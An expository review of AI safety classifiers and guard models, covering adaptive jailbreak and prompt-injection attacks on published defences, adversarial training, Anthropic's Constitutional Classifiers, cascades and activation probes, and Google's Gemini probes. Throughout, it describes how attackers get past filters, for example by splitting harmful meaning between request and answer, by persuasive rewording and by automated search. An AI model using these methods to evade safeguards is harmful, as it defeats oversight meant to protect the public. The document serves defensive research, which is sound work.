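A classifier checks every exchange, so companies have a strong reason to keep it small. The protected model is usually much larger and may understand unusual language or complicated references that the classifier can't. An attacker can look for a form of the request that only the larger model understands. More training examples may not help if the classifier is too small to learn from them. There are also theorems about the limits of weaker filters.

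Direct evidence for this explanation is thin. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) studied a 1.7-billion-parameter guard that the company Sangfor deployed in March 2026. Over the next three months, the researchers identified threats that were getting past the guard and selected six to study. Three put requests in forms unfamiliar to the guard, and the other three involved kinds of harm it hadn't covered. The guard may have missed the unfamiliar forms because it was too small to handle them, or because its training lacked examples. The researchers trained later versions of the same size on these threats, so they evidently expected a model that small to be able to learn them.

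Small size does not seem to be the main reason guards fail. Harsh and colleagues found little relationship between a guard's size and the share of unsafe prompts it caught, with a correlation of 0.21 that could easily be due to chance. In Young's tests, the 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma was more accurate than the 9-billion-parameter one. However, both studies used English prompts, most of which were probably easy enough for a small model to interpret, so the results are weak evidence about whether size matters against an attacker who deliberately looks for something the classifier can't interpret.

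### The history of broken defences

Researchers working on image classifiers had already seen defences pass their tests and then fail against attackers. In the early 2010s, they found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make a classifier mislabel it. These altered pictures became known as adversarial examples. Many teams published defences, but other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

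In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that many published defences only looked robust. The usual attack calculates which small change to an image would do the most to cause an error, makes the change, and repeats. Some defences made this calculation unreliable without removing the errors. They looked strong because the usual attack failed, but an attack adapted to the defence could still succeed. Carlini and Wagner had also shown in 2017 that an attacker could fool an image classifier and a separate detector at the same time. Someone trying to get past both a content classifier and the protected model's own training faces a similar task.

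Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers working on language models forgot these lessons. Many tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or used automated attacks without adapting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes.

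| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or rearranges instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Adds a separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
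| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Uses a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. One kind used calculations from inside the model, another trained a language model to write better attacks, and a third, an automated search, repeatedly altered promising attempts and kept the best. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences in an online competition. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the competitors together succeeded every time, though one person working alone would probably have done worse.

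The four filters are the closest to content classifiers, but the tests used prompt injections instead of requests for dangerous information. Three of the filters were small models of an older type. After each attempt, the automated attacker received the filter's confidence score, which users of commercial models normally don't get. But hiding the score wasn't enough to protect the filters, because people in the competition produced 123 successful injections even in the strictest setting.

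Many successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions. A filter that reads such an instruction on its own can't easily tell that it is malicious, and blocking everything similar would cause many false positives. A larger filter reading the same text might do no better, because it would still lack context. An exchange classifier also reads the answer, which can reveal the purpose of a request that looks harmless.

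Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, so their results don't measure how much effort a successful attack takes. A filter that takes weeks of skilled work to beat may still stop most people who try.

Filters can also be much better than other defences against a particular attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards against attacks written in fluent prose. Without a safeguard, 74% of attempts got a harmful answer. A guard model with eight billion parameters cut this to 3%, while five of the six other safeguards made no clear difference. Even at 3%, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts if the attempts were independent.

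### Static and adaptive attacks on recent models

Many of these studies used models that are now old, but the difference between static and adaptive attacks is still large in newer models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. A separate language model without safety restrictions wrote most of the attacks and saw only the text of the target's answers. Five AI models from different companies judged each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful.

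| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated revision after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial test) | Not tested |
| Branching search, keeping the best attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and branching search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

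Static disguises, such as encoding a request or putting it into a fixed template, almost never worked. A test with only these attacks would have made Opus 4.8 appear to resist more than 99.8% of attempts. The gap between static disguises and the branching search is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because Franco tried six disguises on each request and counted every attempt separately. Counted by request, the disguises worked on at most about 1%, compared with 8.5% for the branching search.

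Persuasive rewording worked nearly as well against Fable 5.1 as the branching search did, even though rewording gave the attacker no feedback. The search ran for at most three rounds of revision, and about half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first round. So good rewording explains more of these successes than persistence does. A longer search might have done better, but the study didn't test this.

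Fable 5 outperformed the other models partly because it often gave no answer. It returned some text in 56.1% of the attempts in the combined row, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got an answer, the branching search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Persuasion still separated the models among answered attempts, succeeding 0.7% of the time against Fable 5, 3.1% against Opus 4.8 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. Refusing to answer prevents harm, so Fable 5's lower overall attack success rate is still an advantage. But its missing answers may also mean that it refuses more harmless requests, which Franco didn't measure.

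The two shared attacks succeeded most often against the newest model, Fable 5.1, but Franco used a different attacking model against it, so some of the difference may come from a stronger attacker. The ranking also depends on how many judges must vote that an answer is harmful for it to count. If one or two votes had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have looked weakest. Fable 5 did best at every threshold.

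These rates don't measure the full protection around a commercial product. Franco didn't model additional filters or monitoring, and expects they would lower the success rates. The requests ranged from copyright violations to child abuse, but none of the ten categories was specifically about biological or chemical weapons, where companies use some of their strictest classifiers. The results also don't show whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, because each success involved a separate attack on a particular request.

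It is also unclear how useful the answers would have been to an attacker. In a prompt-injection test, researchers can check whether the model took the forbidden action, such as deleting a file, but instructions for a complicated crime are harder to assess. Hughes and colleagues counted even incomplete answers as successes if they contained relevant information. Franco's judges could mistake a confident but useless answer for a dangerous one, and people checked only small samples of the judges' decisions.

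## Can training on attacks make a filter nearly perfect?

When an attack gets past a classifier, developers can label the attack as harmful, retrain the classifier on it, attack the new version and repeat. This process, called adversarial training, has so far made classifiers harder to fool, but not close to perfect.

Ordinary training reduces a classifier's average error on a fixed set of examples. Adversarial training tries to reduce its error on the worst version of each example:

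$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $y$ is the correct decision, and $L$ measures how wrong the classifier's score is. $A(x)$ contains every rewording of $x$ that keeps its meaning. For each example, the attacker picks the rewording that causes the largest error (the max). The developer then adjusts the weights to make those errors small on average (the min).

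Nobody can search all these rewordings, so developers train on the worst one they find, which may be much less harmful to the classifier's accuracy than the true worst case. When attackers stop finding failures, the classifier may have become robust, or the attackers may not be good enough to find the failures that remain.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, used adversarial training to try to build a filter with no failures that anyone could find. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that read three sentences of fan fiction and was meant to add one more in which no one was injured. A language model proposed a sentence, and a classifier accepted or rejected it. After a rejection the model tried again, up to 100 times.

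Injuries stood in for the catastrophic actions that a future AI system might take. A completion counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than the story had suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or cut. Illness and death also counted. When labellers were unsure about a training example, the team treated it as injurious.

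The team trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then collected attacks in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages that contained an injury and could see the classifier's score as they edited. They could submit a passage once its score fell below 5%. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased their attacks. In the third, contractors used a rewriting tool that gave them an injurious passage to start from, highlighted the words that most affected the score, and suggested replacements that would lower it. The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples, respectively. Other people then labelled the results and judged only 46% of the handwritten examples and 62% of the tool-assisted ones to be injurious.

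For the final tests, the team chose the strictest threshold that had little effect on story quality. Raters compared completions from the filtered and unfiltered systems, with 50% meaning they liked both equally. The chosen thresholds blocked any completion that the classifier scored above about 0.2%. The table shows how Ziegler and colleagues' four classifiers did on 100,033 ordinary completions, of which 2,447 were injurious.

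| Training data | Misses | False-positive rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories only | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| Handwritten attacks added | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Paraphrased attacks added | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Tool-assisted attacks added | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

Training on attacks made no measurable difference to how well the classifier handled ordinary text. The baseline classifier already missed only about 0.08% of injurious completions. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would only have shown that the miss rate was below about 0.12%, so this test could hardly have detected an improvement.

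The low miss rate depended on a threshold that blocked about a quarter of harmless completions. That matters little when the system can write another sentence, but chatbot users would not tolerate it. Anthropic has reported a false-positive rate of 0.05% for one of its classifiers, which is about 500 times lower.

With the baseline classifier, filtering cut the share of injurious completions from about 2.4% to 0.003%. The 0.003% estimate has a large margin of error because it is based on only two misses. In calculating it, the team gave more weight to stories with many rejections, because each retry is another chance for the classifier to let an injury through. If the classifier accepts only one in 20 completions of a story, for example, it checks about 20 before accepting one.

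Adversarial training slowed attackers down. With the rewriting tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the 95% confidence interval for the 44-minute average runs from 31 to 67. The tool made attacks 1.5 to 1.7 times faster in this comparison, much less than the apparent tenfold speedup in an early test with one contractor.

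The final classifier also resisted many attacks written against earlier versions. Attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses were there from the start.

### What went wrong

Four months after announcing the results, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it "fell well short" of its target. It also added a note to the original announcement saying that the tone had been too positive.

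The paper reported that the remaining failures seemed milder, based on one researcher's ratings of ten attacks on each classifier. After publication, a team member took about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to produce a completion in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious and let it through.

The classifier had also learned surprisingly little from the attacks. At a threshold of 50%, it would have let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back from training, so any resistance it had depended on the very strict threshold. The team thought the 304-million-parameter model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 human-written attacks. They also suspected that it had learned to recognize the contractors' writing, which would help little against other attackers.

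Redwood Research asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had died the day before. In hindsight, the team wished it had rewarded them for the most blatant injuries that got through and had retrained the classifier far more often. It retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool, so they could keep reusing a few simple tricks.

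Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing". He would have counted only clear injuries as failures and trained the classifier to block a wider range of cases around them. Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 follows the same principle.

The team also wanted a task where only a capable system could cause a catastrophe, because its classifier often failed by misunderstanding a sentence. Redwood was mainly concerned about AI systems that misbehave deliberately, and it could learn little about them from misunderstandings. For a content classifier, however, misunderstanding a request can be as dangerous as any other failure.

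Even a much better version of the project could train only on failures that someone managed to produce. Ziegler and colleagues imagined a model that misbehaves whenever a cryptographic hash of its input starts with 80 zeros. Someone inspecting the weights might notice the flaw without being able to find an input that triggers it. The proposed answer was "relaxed" adversarial training, in which an attacker could present other evidence of a flaw instead of a working example. Redwood worked on the theory for a while, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt said in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that it "didn't go anywhere".

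Redwood Research did not conclude that adversarial training can't work, because its own choices might explain the weak results.

### Responding after an attack

A developer can also accept that some attacks will succeed and concentrate on blocking them quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with six known attack strategies and three language models. They took one successful attack of each kind and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained a classifier on the imitations and on ordinary requests, and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.

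After this training, new attacks using the same six strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and modified versions of the strategies succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Across both kinds of test, the average attack success rate was 12% when the classifier trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it trained with all the imitations. The researchers also tried blocking attacks with automatically written text patterns, which worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the modified ones.

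The modified attacks still belonged to families that the classifier had seen, so the results don't show how well it would handle an entirely new family. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know about the method might design attacks around it.

Rapid response only works if the developer notices the attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slower check could identify harmful answers after users had received them. If that check is another classifier, an attack that gets past both will go unnoticed. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* points out this problem in an existing system for updating guard models. Training and testing a new classifier also takes time. Anthropic needed nearly three weeks after the reported bypass of Fable 5.

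Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful answer can do serious damage. It works better against attackers who need a long series of answers, such as a novice trying to make a biological weapon, because the developer may be able to fix the weakness before the attacker gets them all.

### Automated attackers

Redwood relied on people partly because it had no automatic way to check whether a reworded passage still described an injury. Ziegler told Filan that a model that could do this reliably should itself have been the classifier. Language models have since become much better at writing and judging attacks, and a developer can use a large, slow model to train a smaller classifier. Anthropic uses language models to generate training data for its Constitutional Classifiers.

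In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which an automated attacker collects new strategies, combines them, and learns from failed attempts. The researchers started with a version of Qwen3Guard. For each training request, the attacker tried several disguises and stopped when one fooled the guard. The guard then trained on both the disguised request and the original, and the attacker targeted the improved guard next.

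They compared this with simpler forms of training on the same number of examples. The figures are averages over nine public collections of harmful prompts.

| How the guard was trained | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| On a fixed set of attacks | 89.6% |
| On new attacks from an attacker that never changes | 90.3–92.5% |
| With an attacker that gains strategies but doesn't adapt to the guard | 91.7% |
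| With an attacker that adapts to the guard | 95.0% |

The fixed set came from the strongest version of the attacker, so most of the difference is probably due to aiming attacks at the guard's current weaknesses. This supports Redwood's view that it should have retrained more often.

Qi and colleagues also found evidence for Redwood's worry about telltale signs. Their full training included harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones. When they removed the disguises from the harmless requests, the guard caught more harmful prompts but let through only 81.5% of questions about everyday physical tasks, down from 98.8%. With no harmless requests in training, this fell to 58.2%. A rising catch rate can therefore mean that a guard is blocking more prompts with unusual wording, or more prompts of every kind, whether or not they are harmful.

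Two earlier systems, LSA (2025) and MAGIC (2026), used similar loops to train the protected model itself. Qi and colleagues' attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against every released version of both.

### Does each round stop more than one kind of attack?

Each round of training might only stop attacks similar to the ones it used, so attackers could switch to another kind. Or, after training on enough different attacks, the classifier might learn to recognise a harmful request in almost any disguise.

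The best test is to keep some families of attacks out of training and then try them on the filter. Qi and colleagues did this, and as the attacker's pool grew from 50 strategies to 200, the success rate of the held-out families fell from 54% to 26%. When the pool stayed at 50 strategies, their success rate was still 49% after the same amount of training. So training also made the filter more resistant to unfamiliar attacks, and the variety of attacks mattered much more than the number of examples.

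But 26% is still high. An attacker who tried five unfamiliar families, each with an independent 26% chance of success, would succeed at least once 78% of the time. In practice the outcomes would probably be correlated, but an attacker can also choose the most promising family first.

Progress may also slow. *FORK* (2026) trained an attacker and a guardrail in turns and tested every version of one against every version of the other. The average attack success rate fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guardrail's first update, but only to 32.7% after the second. The attacker kept improving slightly between updates. However, the test used only 65 cases, all from the training data, and two of the attacker's three reported gains were about one case each.

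In Qi and colleagues' test, training on four times as many attack strategies cut the success rate of unfamiliar attacks roughly in half. Two measurements are not enough to establish a trend, but if the pattern held, cutting the success rate to 1% would take about 100,000 strategies. It could take fewer if most strategies are variations on a few basic ideas, or more if the remaining attacks have little in common with those already used in training.

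## How are the strongest deployed classifiers built, and what do they cost to run?

Anthropic first described its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. Their training data consists of varied examples that language models generate from a written list of rules, the "constitution". In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

### From written rules to a classifier

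The chemical-weapons constitution lists harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and a much longer set of harmless ones, such as soap-making and high-school chemistry. Without the harmless topics, the classifier's only chemistry examples would be harmful, and it might learn to block chemistry in general. Sharma and colleagues found that omitting the harmless topics also made the classifier less resistant to attack.

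A language model without safety training writes requests on all these topics, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A further model writes new jailbreaks based on descriptions of known ones. To limit false positives, the developers add ordinary requests from contractors. When a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate a new training set without collecting examples by hand.

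The first generation used an input classifier for the request and an output classifier that read only the answer, token by token. In a test with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, about 1.2% had already revealed harmful information when the output classifier cut them off.

### Testing the first generation

The best-known results for this generation come from two different systems. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers made from the same model. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that answered all ten in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the questions across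 all their attempts.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the test showed how well a classifier can resist attacks at a threshold too strict for any company to use in a product.

The second system, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered only chemical weapons, refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and required 23.7% more computation. The extra refusals were about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to rule out chance. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, so covering only chemical weapons partly explains the low refusal figure.

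The estimate of the extra computation is based on 1,000 real exchanges and Anthropic's prices per token. The average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 tokens of answer, so about 97% of what the two classifiers read was input. A classifier that reads everything is expensive mainly because conversations and attached documents are long.

The input classifier also seems to have stopped most of the attacks that the model's own safety training missed. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only its safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% is low because many participants had toned down their questions to get past the classifiers, and these milder versions often produced nothing harmful from any model.

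Besides toning down, the other common way to score well was to get a very long answer that happened to mention many of the points on the grader's list. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. Another report looked like a universal jailbreak until they traced it to a software error that let the system send up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

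To estimate what partial success is worth to an attacker, the researchers imagined a weapons process with many steps, all of which must work. They assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. An attacker as good as the best participant would get a detailed answer for 60% of steps and a partial one for the rest, which gives an average of 77% per step. Over 20 steps, the chance of success is

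$$0.95^{20}\approx 36\%\quad\text{without the classifiers, and}\quad 0.77^{20}\approx 0.5\%\quad\text{with them.}$$

A fairly small loss at each step becomes a large one over the whole process. But in the model, the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each. A real attacker could notice a failed step and ask again.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. About 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline.

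The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally update them after spotting an attack. But a real attacker has more than a week.

### Reading the request and the answer together

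Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for requests and answers. An attacker could split the harmful meaning between the request and the answer. The request then looked harmless, and the answer used substitute terms that made sense only to someone who had read the request. Because each classifier checked only half of the exchange, neither flagged it.

These disguises also make the protected model less capable, because it has to decode the request and encode the answer while solving the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half. A novice would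 gain little from the first attack. The difference between the two is worrying because someone might find a third attack that reduces accuracy even less.

The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the request alone, then keeps checking the answer alongside the request as the model writes. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier already worked well when given the answer too.

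Paid participants attacked the older two-classifier system and the newer exchange classifier, looking for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found 13 in the two-classifier system and two in the exchange classifier, though they sent the exchange classifier only a third as many queries. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work by the participants' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours.

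The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair of input and output classifiers, because a Haiku-sized model now processed the answers as well as the prompts. The old output classifier had been a small model.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

The next step was to stop running the expensive classifier on everything. In a cascade, a cheap first classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a better second classifier. If the first costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

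$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If compute scales with size and the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange it checks, the cascade uses an average of $0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433$ units per exchange, 77% of it in the first stage. Halving the first stage's compute would save 38% of the total, compared with 12% from halving the number of exchanges it passes on.

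This cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software, which together cut computation threefold. The two-stage design accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The design also changes how errors combine, because the second classifier never sees what the first one allows. If the first stage misses a share $m_1$ of harmful exchanges and the second misses a share $m_2$ of those it receives, the total miss rate is

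$$m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2.$$

If the two stages miss 1% and 2% of attacks, the cascade misses about 3%, more than either stage alone. But it reduces false positives, because both stages have to flag a harmless exchange before the system blocks it. The first stage therefore needs a very low threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to send the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming to the second stage, and accepted that it would also send many harmless exchanges.

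### Linear probes

Since the first stage took most of the money, the researchers looked for one that cost almost nothing. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces thousands of numbers, the model's activations. The model uses these numbers to choose the next token and then discards them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

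$$p_t = \sigma(z_t),\qquad z_t = w^\top\psi_t + b.$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. The raw score $z_t$ can be any number, and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Training the probe sets $w$ and $b$ without changing the protected model.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many, because it has to process the text from the beginning instead of reusing activations that the protected model has already computed.

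A probe that checks an answer while the model is still writing it is hard to train, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same introduction to fermentation, and then one explains how to brew beer and the other how to grow a dangerous microbe. The introduction is labelled harmless in the first answer and harmful in the second, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the introduction, even though nothing in it is dangerous.

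Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they averaged the raw score over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3.25 and the probe doesn't flag the text, so a single odd word can no longer stop an answer. The deployed version uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

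Second, they gave some tokens more influence on training than others. The total error for an exchange with label $y$ is

$$\sum_t a_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction at token $t$ is, and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. A token that scores 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4. In the harmful answer, the probe can thus score the introduction as harmless almost without penalty, provided that it recognises the dangerous part later. In a harmless answer, one confident false alarm dominates the total. That matches how the system works, because a single alarm is enough to cut an answer off.

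They compared these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by participants whose work was not in the training data. Either change alone helped, and the two together worked best. Reading all the layers also worked better than reading a few, and let about 1.4% of attacks through. At the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the Haiku-sized one. But it wrongly flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so its lower running cost may come with more refusals for scientists. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, none of them designed to beat the probe.

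### Why the probe and the classifier make different mistakes

The probe and the Haiku-sized classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. They also outperformed a pair of ordinary classifiers that cost more to run. Cunningham and colleagues found a likely reason: the probe and the Haiku-sized classifier agreed less in how they ranked attack attempts than the two ordinary classifiers did. All of them were trained on similar data, so the lower agreement probably comes from their different inputs.

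An ordinary classifier processes only text and may be too small to interpret a disguised request. The protected model has to interpret the request to give a useful answer, and the probe can detect traces of that interpretation in the model's activations. But the probe only adds up numbers, so it can't assess a request against a complicated policy, which a language model can do to some extent.

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

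$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

A probe score that strongly indicates an attack can therefore outweigh a classifier score that leans slightly towards harmless, and vice versa. But the classifier can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't pass on to it, so the probe's threshold still sets a lower limit on the miss rate.

A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a company must train a new one for each model it protects, whereas it can reuse an ordinary classifier across models.

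Anthropic ran this system for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, recording what it would have blocked. The probe sent 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, fewer than one in 100 of those the probe sent on. Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with this system would add about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

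### How much stronger is the newest system?

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The last two columns give the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per 100,000 queries and its 95% confidence interval, which treats discoveries as rare, independent events (a Poisson distribution).

| System | Computation (two classifiers = 100) | Production traffic refused | Vulnerabilities found | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
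|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 1.9 | 1.0–3.2 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1–3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3–2.1 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01–2.8 |

The cost has definitely fallen, but the improvement in resistance is much less certain because all four intervals overlap. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, there would still be about a 15% chance of it having at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities.

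The evidence that it helps to read the request and answer together is somewhat stronger. All three newer systems do this, and they had a total of eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the separate classifiers, a result this good would occur about 4% of the time.

Even these calculations are generous, because queries aren't independent when one participant may use thousands of them on a single idea. Anthropic also changed the test for the two later systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants practice questions with grading guides, and paying more for universal jailbreaks. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, and if so, the rates understate how robust the newer systems are.

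Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the newest system during an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Participants found four attacks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, but they used 3.5 times as many queries. At the same rate per query, red-teamers would have found an average of about 1.1 such attacks on the newest system, and would have found none about a third of the time.

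The two-stage cascade gives a more direct reason for caution. Paid participants sent it almost three times as many queries as the newest system received, and they didn't find a universal jailbreak either. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, though it may be the most informative result in the paper. A bounty with a fixed reward shows only what people will do for that reward, and a better-equipped attacker may do more.

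The refusal rates are also hard to compare. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from a different system, a different year and a sample of 5,000 conversations. In the table, the rate falls by about a third between the old design and the newest, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two-stage cascade had a lower rate than either. These figures also come from different weeks and different protected models, so small differences between them mean little.

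### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has also put probes into its public Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying research on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the request. These requests are hard to identify because attackers and security engineers often ask for nearly the same thing.

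Simple probes failed on very long inputs to Gemini, which can read about a million tokens at once. A harmful request of 100 tokens may sit among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code. If the probe averages its scores over all of them, raising the score of each harmful token by 10 raises the average by only about 0.001. A probe can instead use the highest score from any short stretch of text, but then every stretch adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of 900,000 stretches had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the probe would flag 59% of harmless inputs of that length.

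The table shows both problems. The "selected probe" is the design the researchers chose for further experiments. It learns which tokens matter most, averages their scores within windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. In the last row, a full language model reads the request and classifies it.

| Detector | Harmless long inputs flagged | Attacks in long inputs missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
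|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

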